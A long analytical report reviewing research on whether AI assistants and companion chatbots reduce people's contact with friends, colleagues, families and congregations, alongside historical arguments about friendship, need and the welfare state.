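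The studies of couples also leave out the friends who used to introduce them. A woman who introduced two people might have become godmother to their child, or at least enjoyed having made a good match. A new way for couples to meet has clearly replaced these introductions, but nobody seems to have measured whether friendships are worse off without them.

### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is the tea shop. At the congregation in the earlier examples, several people might stay for coffee partly because they want to ask the retired nurse something. If they ask ChatGPT instead and go straight home, the others have less reason to stay, and a man who has never used a chatbot could find the hall half empty. If members stop relying on each other for advice, they might also lose lifts to the hospital, much as people in Karnataka lost advice when they stopped relying on each other for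 money.

In Britain, broadband reduced participation in voluntary groups but had no clear effect on how often people saw their friends. In Java, television reduced trust in people in general much more than trust in neighbours. These studies suggest looking first at group participation and general trust when measuring the effects of AI. If those effects are similar, surveys that ask whether people still see their closest friends could miss most of the change.

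Unlike television, an AI assistant can answer questions. A villager with eleven channels still had to ask somebody how to bring down a child's fever, or to read him a letter from the land office. An assistant can help with both, so it can remove a reason to call on a neighbour without taking up much of anyone's day. Its effect is therefore hard to predict from time spent alone. Olken's estimates imply that a village loses 0.44% of its groups for each extra minute a day that people spend on television and radio. At that rate, a village where everyone used an AI assistant for 15 minutes a day would lose between 6% and 7% of its groups, but this figure means very little because it treats medical advice the same as a soap opera. The advice might replace a visit to the nurse or prompt one.

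AI can also save people time, which television could not. The secretary of a neighbourhood association may stay in the job for another year if an AI assistant writes up the minutes and finds a meeting date that suits everyone. Broadband also seems to have helped some Germans, by making it easier to find out what events were on. Dating sites connected people who would otherwise have remained strangers. Whether AI brings people together will depend partly on what they use it for, as may have been the case with broadband in Britain and Germany.

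Banerjee and colleagues could detect the damage from microfinance only because they compared whole villages with and without a lender. If they had surveyed only villages with a lender and compared likely borrowers with everyone else, they would have seen both groups lose ties at similar rates and might have concluded that credit did no harm. Most experiments on AI give it to some individuals and not to others, so they can detect what happens to the person who stops going to the tea shop, but not what happens to Bina and Chitra.

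## Does using AI reduce contact with other people?

Heavy users of companion apps tend to spend less time with other people. This is only weak evidence that the apps reduce contact, because people with nobody to see have more time to use them. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses AI. One team has taken assistants away from people who relied on them, and others have asked people to talk to a chatbot every day. Studies that only observe users last much longer but provide weaker evidence of cause.

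### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao and colleagues ran the removal experiment between May and July 2026 and published it in November. They randomly assigned 306 of their 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. The second group took a one-day break rather than none so that both groups would have similar expectations and reasons to stay in the study. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

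| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Sense of having social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Social interactions per day, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
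| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 | Yes |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness is small, and would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant, but it grew steadily over the fortnight, which could mean that people needed a few days to change their habits.

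The result is surprising because about 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so few of them can have been missing a confidant. In their written answers, 7.7% of those who took the long break said they had turned to other people for things they would normally have got from AI. They asked relatives for recipes, for example, or tried out ideas on colleagues. Another 18.8% described seeking out more conversation in general. But 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives, and 8.8% said things had got worse or were mixed.

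Another 9.2% attributed the improvement to having more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices. In other experiments, people who gave up social media also socialised more offline. Nobody in this experiment gave up a different app for two weeks, so part of the effect may come from less screen time and have little to do with AI.

Participants also knew which group they were in, and nearly all the measures were self-reported. In the follow-up survey, people who had taken the long break reported much lower AI use than the others did, by 0.43 standard deviations. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, usage did not differ significantly between the groups. Some participants may have reported the change they thought they ought to have made, and they could have misreported their social lives in the same way.

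Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. People whose jobs depended on an assistant would probably have refused, and people deeply attached to one might have too. Participants received a bonus of $80 for complying with the long break and $5.71 for complying with the one-day break. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% compared with 14%), but the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. OpenAI helped to pay the participants but had no part in designing or analysing the study.

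A difference in loneliness this large would turn up about one time in 36 even if the break had no effect. The researchers also chose a sample size suited to detecting effects three times as big, and when such a study finds a small effect, the estimate tends to be too high. But about a fifth of the people who finished the long break cheated at some point, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

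Two weeks without AI assistants made no significant difference to participants' emotional state or general well-being. The break may have been too short, or the inconvenience of losing a useful tool may have offset the benefit of more company. Either way, the experiment does not show that AI assistants made these people worse off overall. It suggests that they had been spending a little less time with other people in exchange for convenience, perhaps without noticing.

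Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but daily use made no difference. This does not fit the simplest account of displacement, in which AI takes up time that people would otherwise spend together, because the heaviest users should then have gained most from the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. For example, a person who has asked ChatGPT about dinner every evening since 2023 may spend only a few minutes on it, but she may have called her mother to ask before that.

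Taking AI away also does not exactly reverse the effects of introducing it. These participants still had friends and relatives to ask. If ten years of relying on an assistant caused some of those friendships to lapse, a two-week break would not restore them, and a later experiment of this kind might find a smaller effect because participants had fewer people left to ask.

### Asking the person at the next desk

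Some participants in the removal experiment went back to asking colleagues for help. Chow, Deng and colleagues studied such requests in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), also published in November. They asked 248 American office workers to imagine preparing part of a presentation due the same day, while a colleague worked on another part. Each person read about ten short scenarios. In most of them the worker used an AI assistant, and in the rest the worker did the task alone. Participants then rated how much they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback.

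When the scenario included AI, these ratings were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. Willingness to involve the colleague in the task fell by about the same amount. Help-seeking fell most for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by checking a draft (0.26). The drops were smaller and not statistically significant when workers wanted reassurance about their own judgement or had to look something up. Even without AI, people were not very keen to ask a colleague to look things up.

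Help-seeking was also 0.31 points lower when the worker used the assistant privately than when they used it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the conversation. Since the AI scenarios were split about evenly between the two, private use seems to have lowered help-seeking by roughly 0.4 points compared with no AI, and shared use by only about 0.1. Participants said a shared conversation saved them from describing the problem from scratch and showed that they had already tried to solve it.

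Participants rated imaginary situations, and they already used AI at work several times a week and did not distrust it. The worker in the AI scenarios had also just received help, so she would be expected to want less from her colleague. One participant wrote that she still valued colleagues' assistance but would "need it less". The experiment is good evidence that AI reduces the wish to ask colleagues for help, but it cannot show how many conversations are lost in a real office or whether colleagues regret being asked less.

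Some colleagues would be glad to get fewer requests for help, which interrupt people. A few popular experts in any office get far too many. Surveys suggest that workers have mixed feelings about the change. TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* describes one survey in which 71% felt more self-sufficient at work, and another in which 77% wanted more opportunities to brainstorm with colleagues. Brainstorming is also the task for which AI most discouraged Chow's participants from asking other people.

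### Why small debts are useful

People who ask a colleague for help admit that they need it and then owe something in return. Zhai and Qu, in a study cited by Chow and colleagues, found that employees who got help from AI instead of a colleague felt less indebted and more autonomous, and that this led them to seek more help from AI later. This benefits the employee but may weaken the relationship with the colleague, because owing small favors gives people a reason to deal with each other again.

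Small favours also let people test each other at little risk. Someone who has lent a neighbour a ladder and got it back knows a little more about whether to trust him with a house key. Asking for a favour makes it easier for the other person to ask for one later. In 1971 the psychologists Martin Greenberg and Solomon Shapiro reported that people were less willing to ask for help when they did not expect to be able to repay it.

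Suppose two colleagues, Priya and Tom, each ask the other for help about twice a month. Neither likes to owe the other more than three favours. Then Priya starts taking her questions to an AI assistant. Tom keeps asking as often as before, but Priya no longer asks him, so within six weeks he owes her three favours and feels he cannot ask for a fourth. They have stopped helping each other, although Tom has never used AI and Priya would happily have kept helping him.

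This would not happen between close friends, who mostly help according to need without keeping count. It is more likely among colleagues, neighbours and church acquaintances. Fisher (2025) similarly argues in *The Paradox of Help in the AI Age* that AI could shrink people's networks "from the outside in", starting with acquaintances. This is a prediction, and no study has yet tracked favours among colleagues or neighbours before and after they started using AI.

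Some evidence points the other way. Chow and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Pok Tang and others in which employees who often worked with AI were lonelier, slept worse and drank more, but also felt a stronger need for company and helped their colleagues more. If Priya misses talking to people, she may bring Tom a coffee and ask about his weekend. Tom would still need another way to return her help with his three questions.

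### When researchers hand out a chatbot

Most experiments in which people are asked to use a chatbot have studied companionship. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a series of studies by De Freitas and colleagues, reports some of the most favourable results for AI. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube videos or writing in a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People who used the companion daily for a week felt this relief each day, but De Freitas acknowledges in a later review that it did not build up from one session to the next.

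Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, looked for a more lasting change. They randomly assigned 296 students in their first term at university to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like an ideal supportive friend, some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before they started and on the fifteenth day.

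UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* compares students who texted another student, chatted with a chatbot named Sam, or wrote in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although it left students in a less negative mood. Those who had texted another student were also the most likely to keep up the habit after the study ended.

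These findings are compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' results because one team measured how people felt straight after a conversation, while the other measured how lonely they were after a fortnight. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers ask them right after a chat with AI. People can feel better after each chat without becoming less lonely over time.

The human pairs had some advantages that had little to do with the quality of their conversation. De Freitas points out that they had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student is also someone to sit with in a lecture. These advantages call for care in comparing the texts, but they hardly make the comparison unfair to the chatbot, since the chance of having a friend in the lecture hall is a large part of what people offer one another. However,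 new students are surrounded by possible friends, and the results might differ among housebound people in their eighties.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, yet students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suspects that what students lacked with Sam was the chance to give something back. However, *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that helping an AI agent made participants feel less lonely in an experiment with 295 people. Perhaps people can get some of the satisfaction of giving from helping a machine, at least for the length of an experiment. If so, a companion app that asked for help more often might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, and would also be harder to leave.

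De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which university students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion ended up less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who did not get the app. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit may have come from having a new routine or expecting the app to help.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested whether companion apps affect people's other relationships. It assigned 183 Americans to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that includes belonging to a community) or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. After one week and after two, the Replika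 users wanted company and support more than the game players did, but this difference had gone by the third week.

This is only partly reassuring. A trial with fewer than 80 people in each group would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than four times the effect on loneliness in the removal experiment. Ten minutes a day is also much less than devoted users spend, and companion apps have become better at conversation since then.

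Users who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with friends and family, mostly good ones. Guingrich and Graziano think chatbots influence people's social lives by seeming humanlike. The evidence for this is weaker than the study's other evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to see Replika as humanlike. The same pattern appeared, though less strongly, among people who attributed a mind to their word games. Seeing Replika as humanlike also had no relation to participants' scores for social health. Some people may give high ratings both when asked how humanlike something is and when asked how much it affects their relationships.

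Two larger trials lasted about a month. In one of them, in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less with other people, but participants chose how long to spend on it, so the trial doesn't show that heavier use caused these differences. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so it also doesn't show what would have happened to them without it.

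Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly an AI model tried to form a relationship with its user, in trials with more than 3,500 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them. A month of use had no detectable benefit for users' psychological and social health. The three-week study of flattering chatbots is consistent with these results, and it also found no change in how much time people spent with others.

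Taking AI away increases contact, but adding it seems to make little difference. One likely reason is that the experiments concern different activities. Ten minutes with a companion app can easily replace ten minutes of scrolling without affecting contact with other people, whereas an assistant that answers a dozen questions a day may replace questions that people used to ask each other. Another possible reason is that the removal experiment had far more participants than the Replika trial, so it could detect smaller effects. If the first explanation is right, AI tools for work, which people worry about least, may reduce ordinary contact more than AI systems that offer friendship.

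### Following users for a year

Loneliness and friendship change slowly, but the longest of these experiments lasted only six weeks. The evidence over longer periods comes from people who chose whether to use AI.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In each survey, 26% to 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey answered all four.

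Folk and Dunn's results depend on how they measured loneliness. One measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. People who became more isolated by this measure used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader, more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

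Both measures support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only one supports the idea that chatbots then make them lonelier. A single question may detect short-lived changes that a broad scale misses, or it may be noisier. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Folk also warned 404 Media against calling the pattern a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be increasing both their chatbot use and their loneliness. The surveys covered some of the obvious candidates, including breakups. Breakups were followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link.

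Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied more committed users in *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026). They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who chatted more intensively at the start were more likely to be using the chatbots for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason for using the app. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using it.

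At the second survey, users who were more involved with the chatbots spent less time with other people in person. The correlation was modest, at 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of involvement. Well-being was also about 0.14 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of time spent with others. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations, which is the part of the link between chatbot involvement and well-being that could be explained by less time with other people. Even if every step were causal, that would be a very small effect on the average user.

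There is good reason to doubt that every step is causal. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so they cannot tell whether anyone's contact with others had fallen. A man who had recently moved to a new city might have few friends, low spirits and heavy chatbot use even if the chatbot had not reduced his contact with others. How people used the app at the start of the year also did not directly predict their well-being at the end of it.

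The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who stayed in the study had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who dropped out. Some may have become absorbed in their chatbots, and others may have formed relationships with people.

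An earlier survey by the same team, published in August, helps identify who might be at risk. It covered 1,131 Character.AI users at a single point in time, 244 of whom shared their chat transcripts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. Heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, especially if companionship was their main reason, but with higher well-being among people who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful.

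The headline overstates what the data show. Isolated people may lean on chatbots because they are already unhappy, and a single survey cannot distinguish this from harm caused by the chatbots. The finding that people who disclosed more to their chatbots were less happy has the same weakness, because people with more troubles have more to disclose.

Researchers in Finland compared Replika users' Reddit posts over time with those of similar people. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that after people started using Replika, their posts focused more on relationships and showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts did. This is better evidence than a single survey. But in interviews with 18 users of AI companions, many said they had turned to the apps while lonely or grieving, or as a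 relationship was breaking down. Someone whose earlier posts resembled those of the comparison groups may have downloaded Replika because her husband had just died, and his death could also explain the change in her posts.

### What users in AI romances describe

Averages can hide large changes in some people's lives. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Some were with companion apps, others with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

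Many of the relationships with AI companions had started because the person lacked support from other people. Participants said the relationship had made them feel better, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills, such as how to communicate with a partner. Some also said that it felt like a drug they could not give up and that they had become less interested in romance with people. Four of the 16 participants made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

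Less contact with other people can look like a benefit or a loss, depending on the reason. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study said that being treated well by an AI companion had raised their expectations and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them as well. A woman used to contemptuous boyfriends would then have a good reason to go on fewer dates. But the study also found expectations that no human partner could meet, since a companion is always available and never needs looking after. Counting dates or evenings out would show a fall in human contact in both cases.

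These cases come from sixteen volunteers, many of them recruited from online forums about AI companions, so they can't establish how common such experiences are. But they show that reduced contact is a poor measure of harm when someone is leaving a bad relationship, and that a small average effect could include a few people who have largely withdrawn.

### The people nobody surveyed

The best-supported finding about individuals is that regular users who gave up their assistants for two weeks reported seeing slightly more of other people and feeling slightly less lonely. A conversation with an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while. Experiments have had mixed results on whether weeks of use reduce it more lastingly, and none has shown that a companion cuts people off from their friends. It is still unclear whether years of use do either. Much of the evidence comes from two overlapping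 groups of researchers. Several of the same people worked on the two-week experiment and the Character.AI studies, and Dunn and Folk took part in both the student texting trial and the year-long survey. Replications by other teams would add more than similar studies by either group.

Researchers have measured almost none of the effects of AI use on families, congregations and other institutions. None of these studies reports whether participants left a club or stopped taking their turn at shared duties. A few asked whether people felt they belonged in their community, but people can feel that way long after they stop helping out. Zhang and colleagues note that when someone turns to an AI companion, relatives and friends lose company too, which could weaken social capital, but their study did not survey those relatives or friends.

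The removal experiment has the same gap, because Zhao and colleagues asked the people who gave up AI how their social lives had changed, but didn't ask the people they turned to for help. If 7.7% of a congregation of forty went back to asking people for the help they now get from AI, that would be three members. Three more people waiting to speak to the retired nurse after the service might annoy her, or might be enough to keep her coming.

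## Who is better off when people need each other less?

The retired nurse might enjoy a quieter Sunday, and some of the people who used to wait for her might be glad to stop asking for favours. Since the eighteenth century, some writers have argued that friends and relatives treat each other better when each could manage without the other, whereas this report has so far described need mainly as something that keeps useful arrangements going.

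### Friendship after the clan

Much of the material for this argument comes from a chapter that Adam Smith added to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1790. Where the law was too weak to protect people, he wrote, relatives lived close together because they might have to defend one another. In the Scottish Highlands early in the eighteenth century, a chieftain treated the poorest man in his clan as a cousin. In commercial countries the law protected everyone, so families scattered, and within a few generations they forgot that they were related. Smith thought most highly of friendships based on "natural sympathy" with another person's good character, and less of those that people settle into because it suits them to get along.

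The sociologist Allan Silver developed such remarks into a history of friendship, first in *Friendship and trust as moral ideals* (1989) and then in a 1990 article on Smith and his contemporaries. Before people could rely on courts, police and banks, a friend was largely an ally. In the medieval *Song of Roland*, Roland mourns Oliver as a companion who never wronged him in years of fighting side by side. Helping a friend often meant harming somebody else, and a man without friends was in danger. Once strangers would enforce a contract or lend money at a published rate, people no longer needed a particular person for these things. They could choose friends because they liked them and stop keeping track of who owed whom a favor.

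Smith's discussion of gratitude shows how imprecisely people had come to reckon what they owed each other. He asks whether you must nurse a sick benefactor who once nursed you, and for how long. He answers that no general rule can settle this, because it depends on the two people. A congregation's visiting rota does apply a general rule, since it sets who visits the sick and when.

Silver's modern evidence comes from Elliot Liebow's 1967 study of poor black men in Washington. The men relied on friends for daily necessities, and some publicly declared themselves brothers, but they expected these friendships to fail in a crisis. Poverty alone could explain this, since a man with no money cannot lend any. Silver answers that Renaissance aristocrats, who also depended on allies, were just as preoccupied with betrayal. That supports his case, although some of the evidence comes from *Hamlet* and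 *Othello*, whose plots depend on betrayal.

Hill and McCarthy (2004) dispute Silver's reading in *On friendship and neccessitudo in Adam Smith*, arguing that the commercial society Smith described favours cool friendships over warm ones. Smith's chapter also gives grounds for doubt, since he evidently believed that need could produce real affection. He observes that having to get along often makes colleagues and business partners feel like brothers. He also advises parents who want affectionate children to keep them at home rather than send them to boarding school, because living together puts them "under the necessity" of being kind.

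In *Friendship and commercial societies*, Badhwar (2008) defends the more plausible claim that market societies give friendship a more secure basis than any other developed form of society. A woman with her own wages, for instance, can at least afford to drop a false friend.

### The price of belonging

Many people expect relationships to give life its structure and meaning if AI takes over most paid work. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier fears they are right. Collier describes three groups whose members' standing depended on their connections and family.

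At Versailles under Louis XIV, courtiers obtained land and offices through connections. The duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes about rank, including whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. The sociologist Susan Ostrander studied a milder case in a 1984 book about upper-class women in the American Midwest, almost none of whom had a job. They raised money for hospitals and the opera, and about a third disliked the work but felt obliged to do it. One woman still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into a leading local family.

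The third group lived in the West End of Boston, where the sociologist Herbert Gans spent part of 1957 and 1958 among working-class Italian Americans. They passed most evenings with the same siblings, cousins and childhood friends, and Gans liked much about this life. But boys who did well at school risked merciless bullying. One family that moved to a slightly better-off town told him that old friends had stopped visiting because they thought the family was rich. The West Enders distrusted anyone who tried to lead and repeatedly failed to organise against the city's plan to demolish their homes.

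Collier argues that when people get their dignity from a group, each member's conduct reflects on the rest, so they police one another and keep outsiders out. A job gives people a separate source of respect, based on what they can do, so they can ask less of their friends and relatives.

Three chosen cases cannot establish a general rule. Courtiers at Versailles competed for one man's favour, which would make most people petty. Collier acknowledges that most West Enders who wanted office jobs and suburban houses had left before Gans arrived. Those who stayed also valued what they had. In 1963 the psychologist Marc Fried reported that nearly half of the women forced out by the demolition had grieved for the neighbourhood for months, and some for years.

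Research on other close communities suggests that the costs of close ties are common. Portes (1998) reviewed studies of social capital and identified four. Members can exclude outsiders, as descendants of Italian, Irish and Polish immigrants did in New York's building trades. They can make excessive claims on anyone who succeeds, as in Bali, where relatives pressed successful entrepreneurs for jobs and loans and held back their firms. They can demand conformity, as in a Maltese village where people were connected in so many ways that they had little privacy. They can also keep each other from getting ahead. *The downside of social capital* gives inner-city youth gangs as an example.

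An experiment has since given a rough estimate of what relatives' claims cost. In 2016 Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier reported giving women in rural Kenya money to invest, and randomly varying whether other people could see the results. Women chose investments that hid how much they had received, even though these earned less on average, and they did so most when relatives were present. They behaved as if they would lose more than 4% of any income that others could see, and nearly twice that if their relatives could see it directly. A woman who confides in an AI assistant does not have to give it a share of her income, and it will not tell her relatives what she said.

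Collier's argument also complicates the case for unbundling. AI can make people depend less on one another for advice, but if it took their jobs too, they would depend more on one another for respect. Someone who no longer asks her congregation about medicines might then care much more about where she sits in church.

### Love without obligation

Sweden has gone further than most countries in relieving relatives of duties to each other. The historians Henrik Berggren and Lars Trägårdh call the idea behind this the Swedish theory of love. As they explain in Crossing North's *The Swedish Theory of Love*, a husband cannot be sure that his wife loves him if she depends on his income, but two people who could each live alone presumably stay together because they want to. Everyone still needs some help, so Swedes rely on the state for childcare, pensions and care in old age.

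Trägårdh (2022) calls this arrangement "statist individualism" and says that Swedes see the state as freeing them from unequal, traditional ties. Americans think of themselves as rugged individualists, but Trägårdh (2023), in *The Swedish Theory of Love*, says that they depend heavily on their families compared with Swedes. He reports that elderly Swedes would rather depend on the welfare state than on their children, but almost all want their children to visit.

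Suppose ten widows each rely on a daughter to cook and clean. All ten daughters come every week, six because they enjoy it and four only because their mothers could not cope otherwise. No widow can tell which kind of daughter she has. Then the town starts to send home helps. Six daughters keep coming, and their mothers now know that they enjoy it. The other four stop coming and have their Saturdays free, while their mothers have clean kitchens but no family visits. The Swedish theory describes the six well, but whether the change is an improvement also depends on how the other four daughters' relief compares with their mothers' loss.

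Data from the Nordic countries show no sign of the loneliness or distrust that critics of this model might expect. In surveys conducted between 2017 and 2022, more than 60% of people in Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland said that most people can be trusted, compared with about a quarter in Italy and less than a tenth in Greece. Public services may not be the cause of this trust, however. In 2011 Andreas Bergh and Christian Bjørnskov found that countries with higher trust in the past went on to build larger welfare states. Berggren points out that people have to trust the state before they will depend on it, and that Sweden had had the rule of law for a couple of hundred years.

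Older people are also often less lonely in the Nordic countries than in southern Europe, according to the sociologist Marja Aartsen in the Nordic Welfare Centre's *Loneliness among older adults*. Aartsen's university, Oslo Metropolitan University, adds that living alone is a stronger risk factor for loneliness in countries where few people do it. Perhaps a widow who lives alone feels more abandoned in Palermo than in Malmö, where living alone is ordinary. Nordic pensioners are also richer than most, which could explain part of the difference.

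A 2004 survey of older Europeans found that about 7% of parents in both Sweden and Spain were in touch with a child less than once a week, though Spanish parents were far more likely to have an adult child living with them. In 2009 Martina Brandt, Klaus Haberkern and Marc Szydlik reported that where public services were better developed, adult children were less likely to provide their parents with personal care but more likely to help with tasks such as housework and filling in forms. Nordic families therefore seem to have handed over only the heaviest duties.

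Seeing people less often need not make anyone much lonelier. Across 23 European countries, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found a correlation of only −0.02 between meeting friends every day and feeling lonely most or all of the time. This figure understates the link because daily meetings and frequent loneliness are both rare. About 11% of people met friends daily and about 6% were lonely, so the correlation could not have been stronger than −0.09 even if nobody who met friends daily had been lonely. A correlation of −0.02 means that roughly 5% of people who met friends daily were lonely, compared with 6% of everyone else.

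### People the bundle fails

Most of the people in the earlier examples had relatives, friends or a congregation to lose. For people whose relatives are overstretched, hostile or dead, the alternative to AI may be asking someone who is reluctant to help, or going without help.

Blind people provide some of the most direct evidence. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans who used AI systems to read documents, identify objects and describe their surroundings. Many of these tasks had once required asking a relative or friend. Participants said they now made fewer routine requests, felt more independent and could keep some personal matters private. They still turned to people for high-stakes tasks, such as medical, financial and navigation questions. Dey and colleagues conclude that AI mostly extended participants' relationships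 instead of replacing them.

The benefits came with risks that sighted users can avoid more easily. A relative who is unsure what a label says can admit it or look again, but an AI system may misread the label and sound as confident as when it is right. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. Users also have to send companies photographs of documents that they might never show a stranger, though one said that "convenience kind of wins."

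Dey and colleagues chose experienced, mostly frequent users, so people who had tried these tools and given up are largely missing. They also did not interview the users' relatives. The study is good evidence that some blind people value being able to ask less of others, but it cannot show how common this is or whether their families see them less.

Studies of isolated older people have been stronger, though they used simpler machines. In a trial reported in 2013, Hayley Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand retirement home to spend time with Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch, or to follow their usual activities. Over twelve weeks, loneliness fell in the Paro group relative to the other group. Residents also talked to each other about the seal more than about the home's dog. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from talking with other residents,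 which a chatbot on a private tablet would not provide.

New York State's Office for the Aging reported in 2023 that loneliness had fallen by 95% among older people it had given ElliQ, a talking AI device for the home. The agency did not compare them with similar people who had no device, so the figure is weak evidence that ElliQ caused the drop.

People can also reach the isolated without any AI. In 2021 Maninder Kahlon and colleagues reported a trial with 240 adults in Texas, most of them over 65, who received home-delivered meals. Half got regular phone calls from briefly trained young people for four weeks, and became less lonely and less depressed than the rest. An AI companion may be much better than nothing for someone whom nobody calls, but a council deciding what to fund should compare it with phone calls like these.

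Depending on family for a whole package of goods can be dangerous for people whose families reject them. In 2009 Caitlin Ryan and colleagues surveyed 224 gay, lesbian and bisexual young adults in California. Those whose families had been highly rejecting during their teens were 8.4 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who had faced little or no rejection. Respondents already in distress may have remembered their families as harsher than they were, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A teenager in such a family has good reason to want a confidant who cannot tell his parents or his pastor.

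It is less certain that AI serves him well. In 2024 Zilin Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others who had used chatbots for mental health support. Many valued having somewhere safe to talk, but the chatbots often missed difficulties specific to LGBTQ+ people and gave generic advice. The benefit of needing a relationship less is better established for people trapped by violence, as the fall in domestic violence after divorce reform suggests. But what they needed was a legal right to leave and somewhere to go.

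Carers may have the most to gain, but they are easy to overlook because the family appears to be meeting its members' needs. In 2017 Katrine Løken, Shelly Lundberg and Julie Riise reported on a 1998 reform in Norway that expanded home care for old people. Middle-aged daughters of single elderly parents then missed less work, especially those with no siblings. Sons' absences did not change, which suggests that daughters had been providing most of the care. The researchers found no effect on the parents' health.

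This is strong evidence that relatives can benefit when someone else takes over part of the care they provide, and that old people need not suffer as a result. But Norway paid for human helpers, who can give physical care that an AI assistant cannot, such as lifting someone out of the bath.

### Who keeps independence going?

Silver's history also contains a reply to the case for independence. He argues that modern friendship "requires the very impersonality" of markets, contracts and administration. People who no longer need their neighbours need courts, hospitals and wages instead, all of which depend on other people. The widow who would rather not depend on her daughter depends on a home help and on taxpayers she will never meet.

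The Nordic countries made caring for frail parents a public duty instead of a family one, so parents whose children stay away are still entitled to care. AI companies have not promised to provide that care, so Sweden's experience is reassuring only where a public service is ready to take on the duties that people drop. AI is therefore a safer substitute for relationships in Stockholm than in a town where the congregation is the only organisation that visits the sick.

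The blind users' independence also depends on other people. They can let an AI system read the soup tins because someone they trust will still read the prescription. Small requests may help keep that person available. A sister who reads a label every few days knows what her brother is dealing with, and may find it natural to go through a medical letter too. If he asks only twice a year, she may find each request more of an imposition, or she may be less tired of helping and more willing. Interviews with relatives as well as users could show which is more common.

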